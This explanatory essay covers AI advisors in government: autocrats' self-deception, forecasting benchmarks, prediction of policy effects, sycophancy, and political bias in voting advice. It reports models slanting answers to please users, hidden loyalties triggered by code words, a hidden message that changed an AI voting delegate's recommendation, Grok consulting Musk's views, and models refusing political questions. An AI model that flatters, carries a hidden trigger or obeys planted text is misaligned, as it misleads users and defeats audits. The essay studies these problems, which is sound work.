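Mikhail Gorbachev rose to the top of the Soviet Union while thinking much about the system was terrible, and he was unwilling to hold the country together by force. A reliable test of sincerity would probably have ended his career much earlier. Shulman also imagines Iran's ruling clerics noticing that some AI systems weaken their users' faith and others strengthen it. In this scenario, they choose systems that strengthen faith for the public and then for themselves. Since each cleric wants to look at least as devout as the rest, nobody dares to object, and their views become steadily more extreme.

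Leaders also have strong reasons to want the truth, as Shulman's account of Wuhan assumes. A government might try to get honest advice about epidemics while keeping its propaganda about itself, but it would get into trouble whenever its own policies had caused the problem. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated harvests, the central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Farrell and Shalizi, who recall this case, see a modern risk in Chinese models such as DeepSeek, whose developers trained them to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Officials who relied on such models to interpret policy could miss whatever the models were trained to avoid.

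Shulman proposes only modest remedies. Researchers could publicise how leaders come to deceive themselves, which might persuade some dictators to be careful for their own sake. AI companies could refuse to sell propaganda services to governments like North Korea's. Neither measure would stop a regime that ran a freely available model on its own computers.

### Who inside the government gets the best advisor

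A scarce advisor could cause conflict even in a healthy democracy. In *AGI and the division of powers within government*, the economist Tyler Cowen considers several branches of government and political parties in turn.

If every member of the US House of Representatives can consult the advisor, incumbents have a large advantage over challengers, and state secrets become much harder to keep. Cowen compares such access to putting every member on the Senate Intelligence Committee. If only the president and the security agencies have access, they gain power over Congress. The Federal Reserve, which sets American interest rates, faces a smaller version of the problem. If its chair may use the system and its staff may not, the staff's role is unclear. In Britain, the government might promise the opposition equal access, but then somebody could found a tiny opposition party just to get it. A small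 party in a coalition might demand equal access, which would make coalitions harder to hold together.

Access is already an issue. Davidson says that Anthropic held back Claude Mythos from wide release because it is good at hacking, and that at the time of the interview the company was sharing it mainly with American firms. As far as he knew, the US government was the only government with direct access. Parliaments could ask for a version that gives policy advice but can't hack. That version may be hard to make because, according to Davidson, Anthropic trained Mythos to be good at writing software and not specifically at breaking into it. A government therefore has a real security reason to keep such a model to itself, and could also use that reason as an excuse to keep the model from the opposition.

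### Gamed reports and missing data

Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI would give leaders as much control as enthusiasts or critics expect. China's leaders have long judged provincial officials on measures such as economic growth, so the officials learned to manipulate the numbers. If the leaders start reading AI-written assessments, officials whose careers depend on those assessments will try to influence what the AI reads. For instance, a governor who has missed a target could have 20 offices file memos blaming the weather. Officials could also reword a question to get a convenient answer from a model. Hall did something similar when he used one hidden message to change his voting delegate's recommendation.

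A superhuman advisor would be harder to fool because it could compare the memos with weather records, satellite images and electricity use, which the governor doesn't control. The governor could easily invent one excuse but would struggle to keep it consistent with everything else the AI can check. Farrell and Shalizi don't claim to know whether senior or junior officials would win this contest.

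Their other argument is that repression destroys the information a regime needs. Frightened people hide their opinions, so AI trained on what they say and do learns little about what they think. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* calls this the "authoritarian data problem". An earlier abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports an experiment with data on Chinese censorship. The more censorship and repression there had already been, the less accurately AI could censor. It did even worse during crises, when people reveal what they really want. More data didn't easily solve the problem, though data from free countries helped. Journal of Democracy's *Eddie Yang* summarises his warning that autocracies are collecting a great deal of such data.

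Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, add that a regime must decide how suspicious its system should be. Take a city of 10 million people with 1,000 plotters. A system that catches 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will find 990 plotters and accuse about 100,000 innocent people, giving many of them a reason to hate the government. A less suspicious system that flags only one innocent person in 10,000 would accuse about 1,000 innocent people, but it might miss half the plotters. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that this tradeoff is why China swings between tightening control and abruptly loosening it. But near-free AI would make the choice easier, because the police could afford to investigate all 100,000 suspects in detail before arresting anyone.

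The best evidence against the idea that AI fails autocrats comes from facial recognition in China. *AI-tocracy*, a study whose abstract appears in GDELT Project's *The Quarterly Journal Of Economics*, compared Chinese government contracts for the technology with records of unrest. Local unrest led governments to buy more of it, and the purchases reduced later unrest. Yet PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* points out that China's 2022 protests against COVID-19 restrictions spread across the country despite heavy surveillance and censorship. Both findings can be true, because a camera can identify someone at a protest without any honest data about their opinions, but predicting who will protest next month requires such data. A regime could therefore get better at punishing protest while remaining bad at understanding why people are angry.

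An advisor for everyone might even solve the regime's data problem. People would ask it about their debts, their illnesses and perhaps whether it was safe to join a protest. A government that could read those conversations would learn what people hide in public, at least until they began hiding it from their advisors too.

A government's lack of control also does not make its people free. Maoist officials who relied on false harvest figures still caused a famine, and an incompetent police force can still imprison 100,000 innocent people.

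### What each side would have to show

The argument that AI could produce a despotic state needs evidence that governments are replacing the people whose refusal matters most, such as soldiers, police officers and election officials, with systems that put a leader's instructions above the law. Evidence that agencies use AI to draft letters isn't enough. Davidson sees an early version of the logic behind such replacements in DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the American bureaucracy. But Farrell and Shalizi report that DOGE's AI tools often worked very badly, so DOGE is better evidence that leaders want to replace officials than that they can.

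People who fear that the state would become ineffective would have to show that public agencies stay behind even after they adopt the same tools as everyone else. If a housing office had a backlog of appeals in the first year, that might only mean it hadn't bought the tools yet.

Farrell and Shalizi would have to show that officials can keep deceiving AI systems as the systems improve. A government could test this by paying some officials to exaggerate their results and measuring how often an AI with independent data catches them. Farrell and Shalizi's prediction, which they call a "hesitant bet", rests partly on the fact that nobody fully understands how today's models simplify the information they take in, which makes the models hard to bias precisely. Researchers would need to understand models much better to build Shulman's honest advisor, and that understanding may also make AI officials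 easier for a ruler to control.

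## How well AI can forecast political events and the effects of policy

Shulman's argument depends on an advisor that can tell a president how an outbreak will affect the next election and which policies would stop the outbreak. AI systems now forecast events about as well as the best human forecasters. They can also predict the results of many policy trials, but researchers have hardly tested them on the large, one-off choices Shulman has in mind.

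### How to score a forecast

A single outcome can't show whether a forecast was good. If someone gives a government an 80% chance of surviving a confidence vote and it falls, they may still have been right about the odds. Researchers therefore judge many forecasts together. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

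Calibration alone isn't very useful. In a spring 2026 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, the answer to about a third of the yes-or-no questions was yes. Someone who gave every question a 33% chance of yes would have been well calibrated without reading any of them.

The *Brier score* also rewards people for distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. Exaggerating worsens the average score. If the true chance is 80%, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.16 on average (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64), while a forecast of 1 scores 0.20.

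### Practising on the past

A language model learns from text written before a cutoff date, so developers can test and train it on questions about later events. In training, they let the model reason its way to a forecast and reward it according to how close it came. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses this method, called reinforcement learning, partly because good written examples of how to reason about the future are hard to find. Start-ups also give their bots snapshots of past data and rerun the same question with different instructions, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. People can't practise this way because they can't forget how past events turned out.

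Testing a model on past events can make it look like a better forecaster than it is, because the model may have access to the answers. If a developer asks a model whether a parliament passed its budget last March, a news article from February may link to a later headline about the vote, or the model's training data may run past the stated cutoff. Questions about events that haven't happened yet avoid this problem, but researchers have to wait for the answers, and by then developers have often released a better model.

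Forecasts of large political events are also hard to judge because each event happens only once. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 90% has a 70% chance of getting a better Brier score than one who correctly says 70%. Over ten such events, the overconfident forecaster still does at least as well 38% of the time, and over 100 events this falls to about 2%. But ten American presidential elections take about 40 years, and asking 100 questions about one election doesn't help much because a single surprise can decide most of them. A developer can train and test a model on thousands of questions about inflation figures and committee votes, but has very few cases that show how wars start or constitutions fail.

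### AI against expert forecasters and markets

ForecastBench is the main public test that compares AI with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from data such as conflict records, economic statistics and share prices, and half come from prediction markets and similar sites. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents on the dollar implies about a 36% chance.

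In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the benchmark's market questions, which often concern unusual events and so depend less on looking up data. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had projected parity for November 2026, so parity came a few months early.

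This comparison has limited human data. It relies on 39 superforecasters who made their forecasts in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have been settled. The AI systems answered different questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts still date from 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in this objection because it sells human forecasts, but the institute also concedes that its comparison gets less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

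The market questions also come with the market's price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 entries with those prices. 442 did clearly worse than the market, and none did clearly better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench's baseline models, which have no search tools, scored 68.1 out of 100 when given the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 they would have scored by always answering 50%. A minister asking how a rent rule will affect one city won't have a market price to start from.

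Metaculus's tournaments compare people and bots more fairly, because both answer the same questions at about the same time. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the tournament's 297 questions, which ranged from Tesla's deliveries to global temperatures. They competed against the ten bots that had done best on the other questions. The professionals had three days to discuss and answer each question. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of that period and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

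For each question, Metaculus divided the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, took the natural logarithm and multiplied by 100. The bots averaged −1.25, which is about what they would score if they gave 80% to something that then happened and the professionals gave it 81%. A year earlier they had averaged −20, roughly equivalent to 65% against the professionals' 80%. By summer 2026 the gap had shrunk to −0.26 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

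Neither of the 2026 gaps was statistically significant, but the teams may still have differed. The spring result was compatible with anything from a modest lead for the professionals to a small one for the bots. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. The cup is open to the public, so its hundreds of entrants don't necessarily include the world's best forecasters. Some of the AIs' success comes from reading more than any person would. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, says the company's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. The same forecaster finds that AI agents are sometimes overconfident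 and sometimes miss connections that people make.

These results are better evidence that AI matches the best human forecasters than that it beats them. Matching them would already be a large improvement for most governments, including town councils, which could never have afforded human superforecasters. According to the Hindustan Times article, a forecast from superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

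### What will happen and what a policy would cause

An official choosing a policy needs to know how much the policy would change the outcome. Suppose a government is considering a spending package to protect jobs. There is a 50% chance that a recession is coming. The government has an 80% chance of passing the package if one is coming and a 20% chance if not. The package would cut the risk of higher unemployment by ten percentage points either way, from 60% to 50% if there is a recession and from 20% to 10% if there isn't.

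A perfect forecaster would put the chance that unemployment rises at 42% if the package passes and 28% if it fails. Governments that pass it face a recession four times out of five, so the first figure is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%. Governments that don't pass it face a recession one time in five, so the second is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20%. Both forecasts are correct, but an official who compared them would wrongly conclude that the package destroys jobs, when it lowers the chance of a rise by 10 points with or without a recession.

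*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 Astral Codex Ten post based on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a way around this. The advisor forecasts the outcome for each combination of circumstances, such as a recession with the package and a recession without it, then compares the forecasts that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to work through but little work for an AI. The method still fails if the advisor leaves out a circumstance that matters, and nobody has studied how well it works.

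AI may also be worse at "if" questions in general. About a year before the post, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary forecasts. Its researchers expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters. They are now testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can find the true effect of a decision in the game by reloading a save, changing that decision and playing on many times. Governments can't replay their decisions, but the game may show how much less accurate AI is at predicting effects than at predicting events.

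### Predicting the results of trials

Randomised trials are the closest that real policy comes to showing what would have happened without a programme. Researchers give the programme to some people, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. The difference in outcomes is the *treatment effect*. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave AI models the published plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomised, and asked them to predict the effects. The models couldn't search the web, and Vivalt used only papers whose results had come out after each model's training cutoff. Vivalt also asked the models to report any results they remembered. They reported none for these papers, though they recognised some papers that Vivalt had already excluded.

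GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people differ from each other). On a school test with a standard deviation of 100 points, that would be an error of about five points in predicting how much a programme would raise the average score.

Most programmes have small effects, so a forecaster could come fairly close by always predicting zero. Astra did much better, with an average squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Part of the remaining error comes from the trials' imperfect measurement of effects. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract this measurement error, Astra's error was 0.015, compared with 0.038 for predicting zero.

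The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For every model but the oldest, the range contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time. An official could use such ranges to decide which programmes need a trial before the government pays for them.

Vivalt compared the models with simple rules, not with people, so these results don't show that AI predicts effects better than experts do. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues compared GPT-4, a much older model, with human forecasters in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They had it simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, and it did as well as the human forecasters or better. But survey experiments mostly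 measure what people say after reading something, and predictions can correlate highly with the real effects while getting their size wrong.

In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three small language models to simulate 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate messages. The simulated answers were nearly as close to people's real answers as the predictions of ordinary statistical models fitted to human data. But the simulations' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 percentage points, twice the error of the statistical models. The simulations overstated the link between belief and action. The correlation was 0.11 among real people and 0.39 in one model's simulations.

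All three models are far behind today's best, so the size of their errors may be out of date. The warning is still useful to a campaign or ministry that tests messages on simulated voters, because an AI that closely imitates voters' answers may mispredict what would change their behaviour. The same caution applies to *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, in which Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on data from 210 experiments. The model's predictions for new studies came 36% closer to the distribution of human answers. That is an improvement in imitation, which in Li and Ji's data was almost unrelated to accuracy in predicting effects.

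Even a perfect forecast of a trial can mislead a government that plans to do the same thing on a national scale. Landlords won't notice if a trial gives 500 tenants in a big city $200 a month towards their rent, but if every tenant gets the money, landlords can raise rents and take some of it. Vivalt's questions also come from studies that researchers could plan in detail and measure, which excludes policies that nobody can trial, such as leaving a trade bloc. The models tended to do better when the plans were longer.

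### How much of politics anyone could predict

Wiblin objected that some social questions may have no answer that even a superhuman advisor could find. Better forecasters have already shown that some things that look unpredictable can be predicted. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as accurately as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. As another example, Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the people who understood the situation best were more likely to expect a fast COVID-19 vaccine.

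This evidence doesn't show how much better a more intelligent forecaster could do. Weather forecasts become useless after about 15 days because small disturbances in the atmosphere grow, and political forecasts may have similar limits. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of forecasts about sport and film revenues, suspects that people are already close to the limits. In that study, prediction markets improved on simple statistical models by only 3–6%. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* argues in reply that sports leagues deliberately keep matches uncertain, for instance with salary caps, and that world events leave more room for skill. Professional forecasters on Metaculus beat always guessing 50% by about 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for the sports markets. The post gives a 70% chance that AI will forecast far better than the best people.

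These scores don't show how much better forecasts could get. The professionals score about 0.12, which is 0.13 better than the 0.25 earned by always guessing 50% (lower is better). If every event they forecast had a 90% chance of going one way, nobody could average better than 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, leaving little room for improvement. If the true odds were 97%, the limit would be about 0.03, and a perfect forecaster could still cut the professionals' score by about three quarters. Only better forecasters can show which case is closer to the truth, and AI may soon provide them.

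Forecast accuracy seems most likely to be limited where people react to the forecast. If an advisor predicts a disastrous epidemic and the government acts on the warning and prevents it, the prediction turns out to be wrong. In an election, two parties with equally good advisors would each learn which voters they were losing and try to win them back, which could keep the race close and the result hard to predict. AI may also be weak at forecasting several years ahead, but this is untested because the tournaments cover only months. A human forecaster at the start-up Mantic thinks people are still better at these longer forecasts.

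Forecasters have also done badly at predicting AI progress. In summer 2026, the best human forecasters and the best AI systems gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems, within the year. AI solved one within months. Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts see such misses as one long run of bad luck, since AI abilities tend to rise together. Others blame the usual forecasting method, which starts from how often something happened in the past and adjusts a little. That method works well when the world changes slowly, but Shulman expects people to need AI advisors most when AI is changing the world very fast.

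## Whether the advice would be honest and could be checked

A model can forecast well and still give bad advice, because its answer may differ from its best estimate. If a minister who campaigned for a rent freeze asks how much it will reduce building, the model may describe a smaller drop than it would to a landlord. Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) traces it to how companies train models. Part of that training rewards answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like being agreed with.

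### Advice that aims to please

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, analysed how such advice would affect people's beliefs. The AI in their model has more information than the user about a fact that affects what the user should do. Its objective combines accuracy with how well off the user feels, so it slants its answers towards what the user would like to believe.

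A much cruder model than theirs illustrates the effect. Let *s* be the truth, *b* the answer the user would prefer, and *w* the weight the AI puts on pleasing the user. If the AI picks the report *r* that minimises (r − s)² + w(r − b)², then r = (s + wb)/(1 + w). If the rent freeze would cut building by 10%, the minister would prefer to hear 0%, and *w* is 0.5, the AI reports a cut of 10/1.5, or about 6.7%.

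A minister who knew *b* and *w* could undo this by multiplying the report by 1.5. Wary users in Egorov and Sonin's model similarly correct for the political slant they can predict, but they still learn less than they would from an honest AI, because the AI makes its messages less responsive to the truth. The formula leaves out this loss because it always produces an exact number, which the user can scale back up. Real advice is often vaguer. If the minister would hear "a modest effect" whether building was going to fall by 8% or by 12%, they couldn't tell which to expect. A real minister also wouldn't know *w*. If *w* could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1, a report of 6.7% could mean a true fall of anything from 8% to 13%.

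Unwary users take the report at face value. An opponent of the freeze who wants to hear that it cuts building by 20% gets a report of 13.3%. The minister and the opponent asked about the same fact and may have started with the same estimate, but they are now almost seven points apart, and both think they have learned something. This is how Egorov and Sonin's model produces polarisation: people come to believe different things because they want different things.

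Egorov and Sonin find that the distortion matters most when people's preferences and beliefs diverge. It matters less when AI confirms what users already think, which is the echo chamber people often worry about. A pleasing answer can do little to change the view of someone who supports the freeze and is already sure it's harmless. But if a supporter suspects that the freeze will stop building, a pleasing answer may remove that useful doubt. This is a problem for Shulman's argument about leaders, because a leader who privately doubts a flagship policy has the most to gain from an honest advisor but is also the most exposed to this distortion.

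In the model, better-informed users also get more informative and less slanted answers, so the people who most need advice get the worst advice. Wariness helps users interpret the AI's messages but can make the messages themselves worse, perhaps because the AI has to exaggerate more to reassure users who discount its reassurances.

To measure the problem when nobody knows the truth, Egorov and Sonin also suggest varying a user's stated preferences and prior beliefs separately and comparing the answers. In the simplified version, an auditor asks about the freeze twice, once as a user who would like to hear 0 and once as a user who would like to hear 20%. The answers are 6.7% and 13.3%, so they differ by a third as much as the preferences do, which means *w* is 0.5. The auditor doesn't need to know how much the freeze would really reduce building. *AI Pandering* (2026) uses a related method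 on ChatGPT and Grok, with other AI systems playing users of different political views.

A test like this can't detect a slant that is the same for everybody. If a company's model overstated the cost of regulating AI by the same amount for every user, the auditor couldn't detect it by comparing the two answers.

### What flattery does to users

Sycophancy is common in current models. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models approved of what users had done 49% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility in a quarrel. It also made them more inclined to keep using the AI, so a company that removes flattery may lose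 customers. The quarrels were personal, though, and people may behave differently when they ask about a policy such as a tax.

Experiments give another reason to doubt that competition will reward honesty. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average*, talking with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. But participants tended to see the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. If users judge honesty this way, they will leave an honest advisor for a flattering one and think the flattering one is less biased.

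*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. People who used a moderately sycophantic AI made less polarised choices, even though sycophancy by itself pushed them apart. They also did better on tasks with right answers. This is probably because the AI raised points they had overlooked. Someone who leans towards a choice has usually neglected reasons against it, so even a flattering advisor will tend to make their choice less extreme if it mentions everything relevant. Only six of 249 experts predicted both that sycophancy would push people apart and that a sycophantic AI would still bring them closer together.

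These results are compatible, because a flattering advisor can be worse than an honest one and still better than none. Most voters now decide without an advisor, but ministers already have expert staff, so a flattering AI would compare less favourably with the advice they already get.

Slanted information seems to matter more than flattery. The experiment *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (August 2026) randomly assigned people to one of four versions of an AI search assistant. The versions gave information either for or against ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of choosing one, and their tone was either neutral or very flattering. A chat tool at Syracuse University, probably the one used in the experiment, has the same four versions and a control. It draws on a separate set of documents for each side, and users are asked for three to five exchanges.

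Slanted information strongly affected people's attitudes to ranked-choice voting, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. Both effects were weaker among people who had come across the system before. Slanted information had more influence on people who believed that machines are objective, but less on people who already trusted AI. This is odd, and may mean that regular users trust AI for better reasons. Few voters have a settled opinion on ranked-choice voting, or on most other things governments decide, such as the rules for allocating kidneys or recovering renovation costs from tenants.

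### Voting advice in Japan and Germany

Information can be slanted even if nobody intends it. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, tested AI voting advice in the last week of Japan's February 2026 election campaign. They sent questions from 36,300 invented voters to five models made by OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each voter was a man or woman from a town or the countryside in one of 11 regions. Nearly all also took a left-leaning or right-leaning position on the issue that mattered most to them, out of a list of 12. The models had to search the web and recommend one of 11 parties.

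The models based their recommendations mostly on voters' policy positions. A policy position changed the chance of a given recommendation by 50 to 98 percentage points, while a voter's gender changed it by at most 7. But the models overwhelmingly sent left-leaning voters to one party, the Japanese Communist Party. Opposing a change to the constitution raised the chance of that recommendation by 37 to 98 points, depending on the model, although two other left-wing parties held the same position. Miyazaki and Hall found the same pattern when they repeated the test in March with four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

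A general left-wing bias doesn't explain this. When voters gave no policy position, three of the five models recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party 41% to 50% of the time, and four of the five recommended the Communists less than 2% of the time. Miyazaki and Hall suggest the cause is what the models could read. Japan's big newspapers block the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages, while the Communist Party keeps its whole site open, including its newspaper, *Akahata*. GPT-5 Mini drew mainly on party websites in 42% of its answers and mainly on national newspapers in 13%. The models also often mistook *Akahata*, which looks like any other newspaper, for independent news.

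This explanation is probably incomplete. xAI's Grok models cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source, yet they produced the largest swings towards the Communists. The invented voters gave only one opinion each, so a real person who explained more might get different advice.

Refusing to answer can favour one side too. GPT-5 Mini declined to name a party for 21% of right-leaning voters and 16% of left-leaning ones, and for 38% of those with a right-leaning position on foreign workers. In *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, Hall argues that companies trying to avoid accusations of bias have made models so reluctant to judge political claims that they often just repeat them.

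In Germany the errors went in the opposite direction. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, used a survey of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 federal election, which recorded each person's position on taxes and spending, immigration, and climate policy from 1 to 11, and how much each issue mattered to them from 1 to 5. They gave this information to Google's Gemini 3 Flash and asked which party each person should vote for.

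They compared its answers with a simple formula like the one in a *voting advice application*, a tool that matches a voter's stated views to parties. For each issue, the formula multiplies the distance between voter and party by the issue's importance to the voter. If a voter is at 9 on immigration and rates its importance as 5, a party that experts place at 7 has 2 × 5 = 10 added to its total. The party with the lowest total is the best match.

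By this measure, Gemini would have moved just over half of the voters to a party closer to their views and about 12% to one further away. Most of the rest had already voted for the party it chose. The average gain equaled about 1.5 points on the 11-point scale for an issue of the highest importance. People with the least interest in politics gained 43% more than those with the most.

That looks like the opposite of what Egorov and Sonin's model predicts for poorly informed users. But Atkinson and Saproza sent Gemini tables of numbers for 20 voters at a time, so it wasn't talking to a voter it might try to please. Their result suggests that Gemini could help uninformed voters a great deal, but doesn't show whether it would still do so after chatting with one of them for half an hour.

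Gemini's recommendation matched the formula's for just under 70% of voters. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, compared with about 20% for the formula and just under 15% who had actually voted for the party. It recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to fewer than 2%, compared with 5% for the formula. Most of its mistakes matched people with the wrong party on the correct side of politics. Atkinson and Saproza can only guess at the cause: the AfD may appear more often in the training data, or Gemini may place the centre-right parties closer to the centre on immigration than experts do.

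The extra recommendations would add about half a percentage point to the AfD's result if 5% of voters followed this advice, and nearly five points if half of all voters did. Voters who disagree with a voting advice application can look up the formula it uses, but nobody can do this for Gemini.

A single correction for "left-wing bias" would not fix both the Japanese and the German errors. The problems also extend beyond one election. Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Gemini sets of beliefs that matched the positions of parties before Hungary's 2026 election, and found that neither gave reliable guidance.

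### Rivals who check each other's models

Shulman wants people who distrust each other to check the advice. The left and the right would each train a model to predict events, or audit someone else's model, and compare the answers. If the models agreed, a newspaper could report their answer alongside the two parties' claims, and a misquotation would be as easy to catch as an arithmetic mistake.

He would keep the models' rules of reasoning few and simple enough that nobody could rig them to produce a particular answer. To test the rules, researchers would train an AI to deceive while obeying them and see whether it could get a falsehood through. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he mentions an early version of this test by the AI safety group Redwood Research, which had GPT-4 write programs with hidden flaws and then tried procedures for catching them, which caught some of the flaws but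 not all.

The results from Japan are a reason to be careful about relying on agreement between rival companies' models, which is good evidence only if the models would have made different mistakes. OpenAI, Google and xAI are rivals, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, has promoted Grok as an alternative to the others' politics, but their models gave left-leaning voters the same questionable advice.

Suppose three models each answer 81% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, then when all three agree, they are right about 99% of the time. Now suppose they rely on the same sources, which mislead all three on 10% of questions, and each model independently gets 10% of the rest wrong. Each is still right 81% of the time, but when all three agree, they are right only 87% of the time. Adding a fourth model that reads the same sources wouldn't help.

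Shulman's scheme has some protection against this because it trains models to predict events. If every newspaper wrongly predicts that a policy will fail, a model trained on results can correct the error. But no later event reveals which party a voter should have chosen, and the results of a pension reform may take 30 years to arrive. On such questions, the rivals could train their models on different sources, which would make agreement between the models more convincing. Disagreement would also be useful, since each side would have a strong motive to find the flaw in the other's model.

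A *hidden loyalty* is harder to detect. Someone who helps build a model can secretly train it to serve their interests, perhaps only when it encounters a certain code word or situation, so that it behaves normally in tests that don't include the trigger. Shulman's example is a contractor whose AI works for the US military until the contractor gives the code, and then works for the contractor. In politics, the trigger might be a close election or a question about a bill that would break up the company that built the model.

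Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a well-chosen code. Four words picked at random from a list of 10,000 give 10¹⁶ possible codes, and an auditor who tried a billion a day would need about 27,000 years to try them all. Shulman compares the problem to the one Russia and China face with Windows, where they can hire experts to look for secret flaws but can't be sure of finding every one. Publishing everything wouldn't fully solve the problem, because people have hidden flaws in software whose source code was public. A full record of how a company trained its model would still help, since each document is another place where someone hiding a code might make a mistake.

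Outsiders do catch clumsier attempts. The New Republic (2026), a progressive magazine, recounts that xAI once instructed Grok not to name Musk as a leading spreader of misinformation, and that reporters later caught Grok 4 searching for Musk's views before it answered questions about immigration. The reporters could see this because the model's reasoning was visible. Companies also catch some problems themselves, as OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Some audits therefore work, but we can't tell from these cases how many hidden loyalties have gone unnoticed.

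A group that trains its own model avoids code words planted by other developers, unless someone has put them in web pages that everyone trains on. Shulman also suggests having several models vote, so that two honest models could outvote a disloyal one. He thinks all this would be fairly easy once the technology is mature and any competent group can build a good model. Early on, though, one country or company may be far ahead, and it won't want to hand over its model for inspection because the model gives it bargaining power.

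The side that is behind could still use its weaker models to cross-examine the stronger model. Checking an argument is often easier than finding it, so a model that couldn't have produced an epidemic forecast may still detect that it contradicts hospital data. Shulman thinks this could close part of the gap, perhaps on some of the most important questions.

Auditors also have to test the advisor in the form people use. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* describes research in which a persona written into a model's standing instructions determined its political answers, regardless of which model was used. A ministry that wrote its own instructions could therefore slant a model that had passed every audit.

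Someone who can't rule out that an advisor has a hidden loyalty may still be able to use its advice. Dworczak and Smolin (2026) studied how to use an expert who is honest with a known probability and might otherwise say anything. To get the best worst-case result, the user should set a range of believable answers, accept any report inside it, and treat any report outside it as the nearest end of the range. If the probability of honesty is too low, the advice may be useless.

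This rule is sensible but harmful in an emergency. Suppose an official's range for the chance of an epidemic runs from 1% to 30%. The official would believe the advisor if it reported 20%, but would act as if the chance were 30% if it reported 90%. An official who acts only when the chance is above one in three, like the one in the earlier example about blame, would do nothing in either case. Partial trust works for routine advice but fails for surprising warnings, which are the ones Shulman most wants leaders to heed.

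Leaders can hire people to inspect a model, but Shulman admits that most voters couldn't make sense of one even with its code and hundreds of gigabytes of its internal numbers. Voters could look for agreement between experts from different camps, but he points out that much of the public doesn't know or doesn't believe that scientists of all political views agree about vaccines. Dishonest groups could also claim to have followed the same procedure and got a different answer.

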